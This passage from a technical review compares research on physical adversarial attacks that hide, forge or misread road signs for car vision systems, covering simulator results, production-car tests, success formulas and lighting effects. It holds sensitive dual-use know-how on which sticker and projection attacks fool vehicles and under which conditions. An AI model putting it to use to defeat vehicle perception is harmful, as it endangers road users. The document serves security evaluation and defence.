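| 30 mph | 100% | 88.7% | 98.0% | 0% | 53 m to 26 m |

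The attack worked at only one speed, which had the lowest success rates within 10 m and 20 m. The best rate over 50 frames is close to 100% in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the speed where the attack worked from those where it failed.

The other two attacks did not make the car cross the line in any configuration. One of them, which used the stickers Eykholt and colleagues designed for YOLO v2, also had a best rate of 100% over 50 frames at 10 mph.

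Shen and colleagues attribute the failures to the tracker. The attacks worked well near the sign, but by then the track from farther away already existed and was still alive. The last column of the table turns this into distances. To delete a track before the car has to brake, the misses have to begin no later than

distance = vR / η + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, η the number of frames a second and a the deceleration. The first term is the road that the car covers during R frames, and the second is the braking distance. At 10 mph and 3.4 m/s² the misses can start at 12 m, and the attack was strong within 10 m. At 25 mph they have to start at 41 m, where it was much weaker.

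Braking probably explains the high windowed scores. A car that slows at 3.4 m/s² takes about 2.4 seconds, or 49 frames, to cover its last 10 m. In the faster runs nearly every frame within 10 m was a miss, so the best 50 frames were most likely the last ones, when the car was already stopping. Such a car reaches 40 misses only about 30 cm before it stops. This is an inference from the geometry, because Shen and colleagues don't report the position of the best window.

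A window is still the right unit when the vehicle determines its length and position. For a hiding attack on a tracker with R = 40, the tester can check for an unbroken run of 40 misses before the braking point, with no new track after it. For an appearing attack, the maximum over windows is also fair, since a single run of H detections anywhere early enough creates the false sign. The usual score is misleading because it uses a window chosen for convenience, at any distance, and gives partial credit for 49 misses out of 50.

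### From no violations to 100%

Wang, Luo and colleagues ran the same kind of test at 25, 30 and 35 mph with five combinations of attack and detector. The attacks succeeded in about 45% of frames on average, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line. They found that the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

They then redesigned three of the attacks to focus on the distances and sign sizes that matter for braking. They measured the new versions on printed signs outdoors and fed the results into the simulator again. Each table cell covers ten runs. A dash marks a speed excluded by the clean-sign rule described earlier.

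| Detector and version | Per-frame rate, 4–45 m | Crossed at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, original | 71.2% | 0% | – | – |
| YOLO v2, new sign sizes only | 74.2% | 90% | – | – |
| YOLO v2, both changes | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3, original | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | – |
| YOLO v3, both changes | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5, original | 41.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
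| YOLO v5, new distance range only | 46.3% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v5, both changes | 62.3% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

On YOLO v2, the share of violations rose from 0% to 90% when the per-frame success rate rose by three percentage points. Across detectors, an attack with a higher per-frame rate can cause fewer violations. An attack with a rate of 62.3% succeeded in every run at 35 mph on YOLO v5, while one with a rate of 71.2% never succeeded on YOLO v2.

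The outcome depends on where the misses fall. On YOLO v5, the redesigned stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame between 20 and 35 m, just before the braking point for 35 mph. At 25 mph the same stickers failed because the detector found the sign again in almost every frame from 10 to 15 m, in time for the car to stop. A version made for this case raised the share to 10%.

The original attacks' zero success rates depend partly on how hard the simulated car brakes. The researchers give braking distances of about 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph, which match a deceleration of 6.0 m/s². They later tested the YOLO v5 attack at 35 mph with three tracker settings and both braking rates. At 6.0 m/s², the original attack failed in every run. At a more comfortable 3.4 m/s², it made the car cross the line in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker setting. The redesigned attack succeeded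 in 90% to 100% of runs in every combination.

I don't think the results let us attribute the 20% to 50% to the stickers. Comfortable braking from 35 mph takes 36 m, and YOLO v5 found the clean sign in only about a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m. A car with this detector may well run some unaltered stop signs at that speed, and the comparison includes no clean-sign result to check this against.

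The harder braking rate doesn't make the simulated car safe against every older attack. The same researchers tested a printed T-shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian from the detector. The original pattern led to a collision in about 47% of runs on average, and in all runs on YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. The simulated car can therefore fail to stop, so the zeros for stop signs are specific to those attacks.

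### Does speed help the attacker or the car?

Shen and colleagues found that hiding a stop sign worked only at the lowest speed. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that it worked better at higher speeds. Wu and colleagues found the same in 2026, in the most recent test of whole approaches.

Wu and colleagues used a different stopping rule, in which a simulated car starts to stop once the detector has found the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. They recorded the car's distance to the line and sorted the outcomes into safe stops before the line, marginal stops on or slightly beyond it, and missed stops, in which the car never confirmed the sign and didn't brake. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With a patched sign and no defense, the results worsened rapidly as speed rose. The researchers also weakened the patch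 by matching its brightness to the surroundings. With the weakest version, the undefended car still missed more than 10% of its stops at 40 km/h.

The two patterns are compatible because a hiding attack can succeed in two ways. It can make the car delete a sign it is already tracking, which takes many missed frames. This is easier when the car is slow, because the camera captures more frames per meter. At 10 mph, 40 misses fit into the last 12 m. The attack can also keep the car from confirming the sign in the first place, which is easier when the car is fast. A fast car captures fewer frames, 36 over the last 20 m at 40 km/h compared with 72 at 20 km/h, and it has to confirm the sign from farther away, where the sign looks small. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the first three detections seem to commit the car to stopping, so the attack can succeed only by preventing confirmation. In the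 test by Shen and colleagues, the car had usually confirmed the sign early, so the attack had to make it delete the track.

Testing over a speed range that suits one tracker can therefore miss the danger an attack poses to another. *ShapeShifter* would have looked perfectly effective if tested only at 10 mph and harmless if tested only at 25 mph.

Wu and colleagues also slowed the detector to five frames a second, while the control software kept running 20 times a second. The number of stops the undefended car missed depended mainly on its speed, not on the number of frames. If each frame were an independent chance to detect the sign, cutting the frames to a quarter should have made a large difference. This suggests that frames also fail in groups over a whole approach, but the evidence is weak. The control software reused the latest detection until a new one arrived, so at five frames a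 second one lucky detection may have counted several times.

### The software in these tests is not a production car's

All three simulations combine parts that are open to researchers. Wang, Luo and colleagues used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They say the effect on real driving systems remains unclear, and they leave commercial systems such as Tesla's to future work. Carmakers don't publish their values of H and R, and they may not use two such thresholds at all.

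A driving system's design could make an attack harder or easier. Some systems use a map of stop sign locations. Shen and colleagues tested three versions of their software, one of which combined camera detections with signs stored in a map. In two versions, *ShapeShifter* made the car run the sign at 10 mph. In the third, probably the one with the map data, the car stopped at that speed too. Such a map makes a hiding attack on the camera nearly pointless as long as the map is correct. A system with thresholds like those of Autoware.AI, however, loses a sign after a quarter of a second without detections, so much weaker attacks could succeed.

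Which attacks are worth testing also depends on the rule. With spatial memorization, a detected sign stays in memory until the car passes it, however many frames in a row miss it, so R is in effect unlimited.

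## What happens when altered signs are tested on production cars?

Each drive in a production car gives the tester one result, either a reported sign or no report. Testers therefore have to decide in advance where to read the result and which results count as a success.

### An answer from the car's data network

For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues from the car-security unit of the supplier Harman set up altered and clean speed limit signs around a test track in Israel's Negev desert. They drove a car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, varying its position in the lane. The drive-by tests described earlier all stayed at or below 32 km/h. The team recorded the output of the car's sign recognition system from the CAN bus, the network over which a car's electronic units exchange messages. They had no access to the pictures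 from the car's own camera, so they filmed the laps with a dashboard camera.

Morgulis and colleagues designed each altered sign to produce a particular wrong limit. The system reported the true limit, reported the attacker's limit, reported nothing, or froze for about a minute. The team counted the attacker's limit as a success, along with a freeze, since it disabled the whole system. They counted the true limit as a failure, along with no report, since ignoring a tampered sign is a sensible response.

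By this rule, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked in almost every lap. Each trial is one printed sign judged over several laps. Counting no report as a failure can only lower the rate. If a car reports nothing at an altered 50 km/h sign, the driver isn't shown the true limit, and later tests of hiding attacks on cars count this as a success.

The 40% success rate is also due in large part to selection. The team displayed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 m away at a range of angles. Because the car's own system worked only while the car was moving, they ran the photographs through a different classifier, which they had not used to make the signs. They kept roughly 100 candidates that fooled this classifier at more than 90% of the positions from which it read the clean sign correctly, then chose by hand which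 ones to print. They had initially expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool an unknown system. An attacker could select signs in the same way, so the 40% figure is relevant to the threat, but it is a poor guide to how often a typical altered sign would work.

### A strip of tape and one new car

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a test on two Teslas built in 2016, a Model S and a Model X, with Mobileye cameras. In the laboratory, stickers on a 35 mph sign had made the security company's own classifier read 45 mph. The Teslas displayed 85 mph. The team then removed stickers to find when the attack would fail, and the car still misread the sign when only a short strip of black tape remained.

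Removing the stickers served as a control that most sticker tests lack. McAfee's own classifier still read the sign correctly when the team put stickers in random places, but the car misread a sign with plain tape on it. The car's error therefore came from a weakness in how that camera read one digit and didn't depend on a computed pattern.

This is also the only production-car test here in which the sign changed how the car moved. If the driver tapped a lever twice, the Teslas' cruise control could take its target speed from the sign, and the car then started to accelerate toward 85 mph. For safety, the researchers braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee reports that the misreading was highly reproducible but gives no success rate. A 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, in what McAfee calls very limited testing.

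Jia and colleagues judged their attacks by the display of a single car, a 2021 model that recognized only speed limit signs. With a clean 40 km/h sign, the display showed 40 after the car had passed. They also drove past one sign altered for a hiding attack and one altered for an untargeted misclassification. The display did not show 40 for either sign, and they counted both attacks as successes.

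The two attacks were meant to cause different failures, but a missing 40 shows only that the car failed to report the true limit. The software might have overlooked the sign, or read a wrong limit and discarded it as implausible. Jia and colleagues did not say how many times they drove past each sign, but they later confirmed to Wang, Xie and colleagues that they had tried each one once.

### Four cars on a parking roof

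Wang, Xie and colleagues wanted to know whether published attacks work on production cars in general. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and list five possible models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they tested.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only hiding attacks, on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They chose the three published attacks that had already worked on physical signs against models other than the one used to build them: the 2018 stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and the one by Jia and colleagues. They rebuilt the attacks because none of the three teams had released code, then compared them with the published versions on the original detectors. The rebuilt attacks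 succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of frames, in that order, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the papers. Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

The researchers built each attack on two source models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patches for each sign. Car C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize only speed limits, and C2 recognizes both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With six patches per pair, there were 30 combinations, and they drove each one three times.

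The team ran the tests in an empty rooftop parking area. Each car started about 50 m from the sign, too far for any of the four cars to detect a clean sign, and approached at 5 mph (8 km/h), the parking structure's speed limit. The team positioned the signs as US rules require for a road. Because the signs were newly placed and not on any map, the cars could not have used map data to correct for a missed sign.

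An attack counts as a success if the car isn't displaying the sign when the driver has to react to it. For a stop sign, that is before the car passes the sign, and for a speed limit, it is as the car passes.

All the clean signs appeared on the displays in all three runs. The table shows how many of the six patches hid each sign. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below.

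| Car | Stop sign hidden by | 25 mph sign hidden by | Keeps a sign in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 patches | not recognized by this car | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | not recognized by this car | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | not recognized by this car | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two patches worked in all three runs and the other 28 combinations failed in all three, for an overall success rate of 2 out of 30, or 6.67%. The three original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%.

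The 51.6% average counts frames on research detectors, while the 6.67% average counts combinations of car, sign and patch. The results behind the 6.67% were also uneven, since a third of the patches worked on C2's stop sign recognition and none worked anywhere else. An attacker who knew that the target was a C2 would use a patch that works on it.

The published transfer rates also did not predict which attacks would work on a car. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed in all 30 of its drives. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest, 18.9%, but its Faster R-CNN version was one of the two patches that worked. The other was the YOLO v5 version of the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*.

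Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. They added up all sales of the five brands, including one they didn't test, and assumed that every model of a brand behaves like the one tested. The figure is better read as the combined market share of those brands. Still, four cars are a much broader sample than the single cars used in earlier tests.

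### The sign that was no longer there

To investigate why the patches failed, the team ran an experiment using only unaltered signs. They parked a car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove the car past the empty spot. They did this three times for each combination of display time and waiting time.

For a speed limit, the researchers watched whether the limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot. For a stop sign, they watched whether the symbol stayed on and then went out as the car passed. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute, while C1 never did. A tracker of the kind described in the previous section would have deleted the sign within about three seconds.

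This evidence for spatial memorization leaves some limits open. These cars can store a sign after seeing it for one second, but the experiment did not include shorter times, so the minimum might be a few frames. C1 no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds, the shortest wait tested, but it might still store signs for several seconds. The longest wait was a minute, so the claim that the cars store a sign until they have passed it, however long that takes, is an extrapolation. However, the display changed at the sign's old position, which suggests that the software ties the memory to a place.

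### From frames to drives

This kind of memory changes how a per-frame success rate relates to the result over a whole drive. Wang, Xie and colleagues account for this with two formulas, one for hiding attacks and one for appearing attacks.

Let d be the distance from which the system can detect a clean sign, and divide it into n equal distance bins. In bin i the attack succeeds in a share fᵢ of the frames. Let t be the shortest time for which the software has to detect a sign in order to store it. At speed v the car travels a distance vt in that time, so the approach contains

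m = d / (vt)

stretches, and the software could store the sign in any one of them. A hiding attack has to succeed in all m stretches, because a single one in which it fails is enough for the car to store the real sign. If the stretches are independent, the chance of success over the whole drive is the product of the success rates in the stretches. Each bin contains m/n stretches, so its rate enters the product m/n times:

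SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt)), multiplied over i = 1 to n

An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one stretch. It fails over the whole drive only if it fails in every one, which has the probability ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)). Its success rate is the rest:

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

The stickers by Eykholt and colleagues serve as an example, since the earlier sections give their rates on YOLO v2. From the nearest 5 m bin to the one ending at 30 m, they hid the stop sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames. A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 m in a second. If it needs one second to store a sign, then m = 30 / 13.4 = 2.24, and the exponent for each of the six bins is 2.24 / 6 = 0.373:

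SysHA = 0.418^0.373 × 0.100^0.373 × 0.238^0.373 × 0.654^0.373 × 0.999^0.373 × 1^0.373 ≈ 0.15

The plain average over the same bins is 56.8% per frame, but the rate per drive is only about 15%. If half a second is enough, the exponent doubles and the rate per drive falls to about 2%.

The next table does the same for all three attacks, each on the detector used to build it. The last column gives the published values, which are averages over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over 20 values of t between 0.05 and 1 second.

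| Attack | Average per-frame rate, 0–30 m | SysHA at 30 mph, t = 1 s | SysHA at 30 mph, t = 0.5 s | Published SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 15% | 2% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 70% | 50% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 7% | 0.5% | 5.2% |

For the stickers in the first row, the printed formula gives an average of about 4.9% over the same speeds and times, compared with the published 6.6%. The difference is probably due to a rule missing from the formula. When a stretch overlaps several bins, Wang, Xie and colleagues average the rates of those bins, which reduces the effect of a single low rate.

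Starting the recording farther away adds bins in which the detector misses every sign, clean or altered. These bins raise the plain average but don't change SysHA, because each enters it as a factor of 1. An unaltered sign also gets a SysHA of zero if the detector finds it in every frame of any one bin, so SysHA in effect already accounts for the baseline.

### Hiding and appearing attacks change places

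*Seeing isn't Believing* contains both a hiding attack and an appearing attack, which Wang, Xie and colleagues compared by the old per-frame measure and the new whole-drive measure. On the detector used to build them, the hiding attack succeeded in 87.1% of frames, about three times the rate of the appearing attack. Over a whole drive, the appearing attack did better, with a SysAA of 87.6% compared with a SysHA of 45.1% for the hiding attack.

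On six detectors that the attacker had not used, the hiding attack again had the higher per-frame rate, at 38.9%, but a SysHA of only 12.4%, compared with a SysAA of 64.2% for the appearing attack.

A higher per-frame success rate can also leave SysAA almost unchanged. *Seeing isn't Believing* introduced a design that nests a small pattern for short range inside a large one for long range. When Wang, Xie and colleagues added it to an appearing attack by Eykholt and colleagues, the average per-frame rate rose from below 70% to above 80%. SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already worked somewhere along the road in nearly every simulated drive. Against a car with this kind of memory, a more elaborate appearing attack would give the attacker almost no advantage.

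### How far to trust the formulas

The most doubtful assumption is that an attack's success in one stretch of the approach is independent of its success in the others. If an attack succeeds in 50% of frames everywhere and the approach has five stretches, the formulas give a success rate of 3% for a hiding attack and 97% for an appearing attack. But if the day's light or the print quality makes an attack succeed or fail in all five stretches together, both kinds succeed in 50% of drives. Real drives fall between these cases, so SysHA is probably too low and SysAA too high.

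The car results suggest that repeated runs of the same combination were strongly dependent. If each run had succeeded by chance at the overall rate of 6.67%, about six of the 30 combinations should have had one or two successes in three runs, but none did. Whether a patch worked seems to have depended on the patch and the car, and hardly at all on chance differences between runs. SysHA is therefore more useful for ranking attacks than for predicting the share of drives in which one will succeed. A later section discusses how much three runs can establish.

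The SysHA formulas also overstate the attacker's chances by treating the share of missed frames as the chance of missing the sign over the whole stretch. At 20 frames a second, an attack that hides the sign in 40% of the frames in one second still leaves 12 detections. A real system would very likely store the sign from those, but the formula gives the attacker a 40% chance of success.

The bins can also cause the opposite error. A car at 30 mph crosses a 5 m bin in 0.37 seconds. If the attack fails completely in that bin, the printed formula sets SysHA to zero, even when the car needs a full second to store a sign and so could not do so in that bin alone. The averaging rule mentioned above exists for such cases.

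Wang, Xie and colleagues also offer a proof that SysAA is never smaller than SysHA when the per-frame rates are equal. The proof expands a product into a sum over every combination of successes and failures across the bins. Those terms add up to 1 only if the exponent d/(nvt) is 1, meaning that the car crosses one bin in time t. The exponent in the example above was 0.373, so the printed proof doesn't cover it.

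The result itself is still correct whenever m is at least 1, and a short argument shows why. Write a for the average of the fᵢ. SysHA is the geometric mean of the fᵢ raised to the power m, and a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so SysHA ≤ a^m. In the same way, the chance that the appearing attack fails is at most (1 − a)^m. For m ≥ 1,

a^m + (1 − a)^m ≤ a + (1 − a) = 1

so SysHA and the chance that the appearing attack fails add up to at most 1. SysHA is therefore no larger than 1 minus that chance, which is SysAA. The condition m ≥ 1 requires only that the approach last at least as long as the software needs to store a sign. Below that the inequality can fail. With all rates at 50% and m = 0.5, SysHA is 71% and SysAA 29%, but a car that passes the sign that quickly couldn't store it anyway.

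If the per-frame rate x is the same in every stretch, SysHA is x^m and SysAA is 1 − (1 − x)^m. The gap between them is largest at x = 50%, where it is 50 percentage points for m = 2 and 93.8 points for m = 5. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe the gap as at least 50 points for m = 2 and up to 93.8 points for m = 5, but the 50-point figure is also a maximum. At x = 90% the gap is 18 points for m = 2 and 41 points for m = 5, and at 0% or 100% there is none.

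### Did memory defeat the patches?

Wang, Xie and colleagues call spatial memorization a potential major factor in the low success rate on the cars. They support this by comparing the cars with six research detectors, against which the three hiding attacks succeeded in 39.1% of frames on average. SysHA reduces this to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% measured on cars.

The results from the cars support this idea less strongly. All six patches failed on C1, which has no long-term memory, and the only car that any patch fooled was C2, which has one. Four cars are too few to refute the idea, but patches can clearly fail without long-term memory. The patches may not have transferred to the carmakers' detectors, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because the display doesn't show individual frames.

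Attacks may also transfer unevenly across research detectors, as they did across the cars. The stickers by Eykholt and colleagues have a published SysHA of 14.5% across the six detectors, but the formula gives only about 4% when applied to the average rates in each distance bin. The difference probably arises because the stickers hid the sign almost completely from one or two detectors and had little effect on the rest.

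The test speed also made the attacks less likely to succeed. At 5 mph a car covers 2.2 m per second, so the last 30 m contain more than 13 one-second stretches, compared with just over two at 30 mph. With the per-frame rates from YOLO v2, the SysHA of the stickers drops from 15% at 30 mph to about 0.001% at 5 mph. The SysHA of the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* drops from 70% to 12%. To succeed in half of all drives at 5 mph, a hiding attack would need a success rate of about 95% in every stretch.

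A hiding attack that failed on the roof might therefore work at road speed on a car with memory, so the 6.67% may underestimate the risk. It could also overestimate the risk, because faster driving blurs the pattern. The two patches that fooled C2 look more impressive because they kept the sign off the display during an approach that took more than 20 seconds. Repeating the test at 25 or 30 mph on a closed road would show which effect is stronger.

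### False signs on two cars

The most recent of these car tests, from November 2025, is by Ma and colleagues, whose 97% success rate appeared in the first section. They tried their appearing attack, DiffSign, on cars from two leading brands. One of the cars doesn't recognize stop signs, so they mainly used a pattern meant to register as a 5 km/h speed limit. On the other car they also tried one meant to register as a "Children Crossing" sign. On a sunny afternoon, they placed the patterns directly in front of the car and off to the side, and drove past ten times in each scenario.

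If a car remembers signs, a false sign stored during one run could influence later runs, and one success could be counted as ten. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues moved the car away from the site after every run and made sure its memory was clear, following advice from Wang, Xie and colleagues.

The 97% is an overall figure, and the paper gives no counts for the separate scenarios. It would fit 29 successes in 30 drives, for example. Ma and colleagues also don't state the driving speed, and they did not drive past a harmless poster for comparison. A car is unlikely to report a 5 km/h limit by accident, though, so the missing comparison matters less than a missing clean-sign baseline would in a hiding test.

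An appearing attack also has to be tested on people, because a poster that they too take for a road sign is just a forged sign. Ma and colleagues showed images to 121 people and asked whether each contained a real sign of a given type. For DiffSign's images 21% said yes, compared with 90% for pictures of real signs. Most people would therefore not see a sign where the car did, but a sizeable minority would.

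(Projected images can have a similar effect. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* shows a drone projecting a false speed limit onto a building, after which an add-on Mobileye unit in a Renault Captur changed its displayed limit from 30 to 90 km/h.)

### Why one study found 97% and another 6.67%

The table lists the five production-car tests.

| Test | Cars | Attack | Speed | One trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
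| Morgulis and colleagues | One | Misclassification | 30–70 km/h | A printed sign over several laps | About 40% |
| McAfee | Two Teslas from 2016 | Misclassification | – | – | 35 mph read as 85 mph, no rate |
| Jia and colleagues | One from 2021 | Hiding and untargeted misclassification | – | One drive per sign | Both worked |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Four from 2023–2024 | Hiding | 8 km/h | Car, sign and patch, three runs each | 2 of 30 |
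| Ma and colleagues | Two | Appearing | – | One drive, ten per scenario | 97% |

The results of Wang, Xie and colleagues and those of Ma and colleagues don't contradict each other, because one team tried to hide signs and the other to make them appear. On a car with spatial memorization, the formulas predict that the appearing attack works much better than the hiding attack.

The two studies differ in more than memory, since DiffSign also transfers much better than the three hiding attacks. On a sunny day, head-on, it produced a false stop sign in about 90% of frames on research detectors that Ma and colleagues had not used to build it. The hiding attacks reached 39.1% on such detectors. An attack with DiffSign's per-frame rate would have done fairly well on many cars even without memory. The cars, the signs and probably the speeds also differed.

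None of the five studies tried a hiding attack and an appearing attack on the same car, so no one has measured how much of the difference comes from memory. A direct test would compare C1 with a car that stores signs. If memory is the main reason, an appearing attack that works only over the last 10 m should succeed often on the car that stores signs and noticeably less often on C1. A fair comparison would have to use stop signs, which C1 displays before the car reaches them, so C2 is the only suitable partner among the four.

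## Which light, weather and times of day have been tested?

Wang, Xie and colleagues drove production cars past the signs on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, when a light meter measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface). Ma and colleagues also tested their cars on a sunny afternoon. We can't tell from either result what the cars would report at dusk, at night or in rain.

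### How light changes a printed sign

A printed pattern only reflects light, so its white and black areas brighten and darken together, and the ratio of their brightness stays the same. A camera that adjusts its exposure therefore records much the same pattern in sun as under cloud. Low sun, long exposures and headlamps change the recorded pattern.

The sun's position matters because an upright sign and flat ground receive different amounts of light. When the sun is 60° above the horizon and directly in front of the sign, the sign's face receives 50% as much direct sunlight as a surface facing the sun (cos 60°), and the ground receives 87% (sin 60°). At 20°, the sign receives 94% and the ground 34%. If the sun is behind the sign, the face receives only light from the sky and the surroundings. Lux readings from different tests are therefore hard to compare unless the testers held the meter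 against the sign in each one.

Glossy paper and laminate also reflect the sun like a weak mirror, and the glare can wash out the pattern. For a camera 1.4 m above the road and 10 m from a sign 2 m up, this happens when the sun is directly behind the car and about 3° above the horizon. For a sign 5.5 m up, it happens at about 22°. Tilting the sign by 5° shifts the sun angle that causes glare by 10°, and a wrinkled poster can produce glare with the sun in many positions. Tests under a high sun mostly avoid this glare on upright signs.

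Cameras need longer exposures in dim light. *SLAP* (2020), which tests patterns projected onto a stop sign, lists a webcam's automatic exposure times as 33 milliseconds at 120 lux, 18 at 300 lux and 9 at 600 lux. By the blur formula used earlier, a 10 cm sticker would smear over 55% of its width at 120 lux and 15% at 600 lux, if the sign is 3 m to the side and the car is 20 m away, travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h).

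Exposure time is roughly inversely proportional to the light. If this were true up to 18,000 lux, the webcam would need about 0.3 milliseconds, and the smear would be about half a percent. Drive-by tests in sunshine therefore have almost no motion blur. At night, a car's camera may limit its exposure time and amplify the signal instead, which replaces some of the blur with noise.

### Which conditions researchers have covered

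The table includes attacks that use light instead of ink because lighting conditions affect them most. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, shone an infrared lamp through a printed film onto signs. People can't see this light, but cameras without an infrared filter detect it. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* tests the spinning infrared display described earlier.

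In the table, a question mark means that the light or weather is unclear, and a dash means no reported test or figure.

| Study | Attack | Sun | Cloud | Dusk | Night | Rain or fog | Measured lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017 | Printed | ? | ? | – | – | – | Light not controlled |
| Jia and colleagues | Printed | Yes | Yes | – | Yes, to 25 m | – | – |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Printed | Yes | – | – | – | – | 25,000–30,000 |
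| Ma and colleagues | Printed | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | 18,000; 7,000; 80 |
| *SLAP* | Projected | – | – | Yes | – | – | 120 on the road, 120–600 indoors |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Infrared | ? | ? | ? | ? | – | About 1,000 |
| *The Spectrum Strikes Back* | Infrared | – | – | – | Yes, with headlamps | – | – |

The time of day is a poor guide to how much light there is. According to *SLAP*, a clear sunset gives about 400 lux and an overcast one about 40. Ma and colleagues ran their night tests at 80 lux, which is brighter than an overcast sunset. A sign on an unlit country road at night would get far less.

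### Printed attacks from noon to night

Ma and colleagues filmed their printed posters at the same distances and angles in all three kinds of light. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported the false sign.

| False sign | Sunny, 18,000 lux | Cloudy, 7,000 lux | Night, 80 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

At night, the stop-sign attack's success rate fell by almost half, mostly at longer distances, while the speed-limit attack's fell by about one percentage point. Ma and colleagues suggest that low visibility caused the drop, but that doesn't explain why the speed-limit attack was barely affected. The two attacks used different patterns, and the detectors were trained on different data, so the experiment can't show which difference made the speed-limit attack more robust.

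Their overall rate of 83.3% is close to the plain average of the six figures. The two signs average 91.6% in sunshine and 72.2% at night, so the overall rate can differ by up to 19 points depending on the mix of conditions. Ma and colleagues also argue that the stop-sign attack could reach 100% at night on a car with spatial memorization. They infer this from video, since they drove their production cars past the signs only by day.

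Jia and colleagues found that the effect of darkness depends on the attack. Their hiding attack worked best in sunshine. Under cloud, its success rate fell to 50% at a wide angle at 15–20 m and head-on at 25–30 m. At night, it fell below 70% at some angles between 10 and 15 m. The success rate of their untargeted misclassification attack fell below 60% head-on at 15–20 m at night.

Their appearing attack, by contrast, did best at night, especially between 10 and 20 m. Within 10 m in the dark, however, it rarely succeeded, and the targeted misclassification attack almost failed too. If a speed limit display uses every frame until the car passes the sign, those last 10 m may determine whether an attack works.

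The night tests stopped at 25 m because of poor visibility, while the daytime tests went to 30 m. A fair comparison of day and night therefore has to leave out the farthest daytime distance bin.

### Headlamps, reflective signs and paper stickers

Real road signs have retroreflective sheeting, which sends light back toward its source. Seen from far away in a car's own headlamps, it can look hundreds of times brighter than white paper. A paper sticker on such a sign therefore looks nearly black at night, whatever its printed color, and a multicolored pattern becomes a set of dark shapes. This could ruin a pattern that depends on its white areas, but it could also help a hiding attack by breaking up the letters on the sign.

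None of the studies in the table tested paper stickers on a reflective sign in headlamp light. Jia and colleagues made their altered signs from the same material as real ones, so the pattern also reflected light. They say strong reflections hid the pattern in the untargeted attack at night. Paper stickers would instead be too dark, so the night results probably don't apply to them.

Two other studies found that headlamps made little difference. Zimmer and colleagues saw no significant effect at distances of 4 to 9 m, and note that regulations limit dipped headlamps to about 22 lux on a sign 2 m high and 9 m away. In the *SLAP* tests, a car drove toward the sign with its headlamps on, and their light was negligible next to the projector's. *SLAP* predicts that high beams would weaken the attack.

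I would not apply either result to printed stickers, because both attacks add light to the sign, so the pattern doesn't depend on the headlamps, and both were tested at short distances. Distance matters because retroreflective sheeting sends most of the light back within a degree or two of its source. If the camera sits 0.7 m above the headlamps, the angle between them, as seen from the sign, is about 4.5° at 9 m but only 1.3° at 30 m, so the camera gets the brightest reflection at long range. Measuring lux on the sign's face doesn't capture this effect, because it covers only the light arriving at the sign.

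An attacker can also use the effect deliberately. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Retroreflective Patches*, propose patches that reflect light from a car's headlamps back at its camera. They describe the patches as particularly effective at night, so testing them only by day would miss the attack. The same group developed the idea further in *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025).

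### When the pattern is made of light

A projector adds light to the sign, whereas ink only reflects what is already there. If the surroundings put A lux on the sign and the projector adds up to P lux, the brightest and darkest parts of an evenly colored surface differ by the ratio

(A + P) / A

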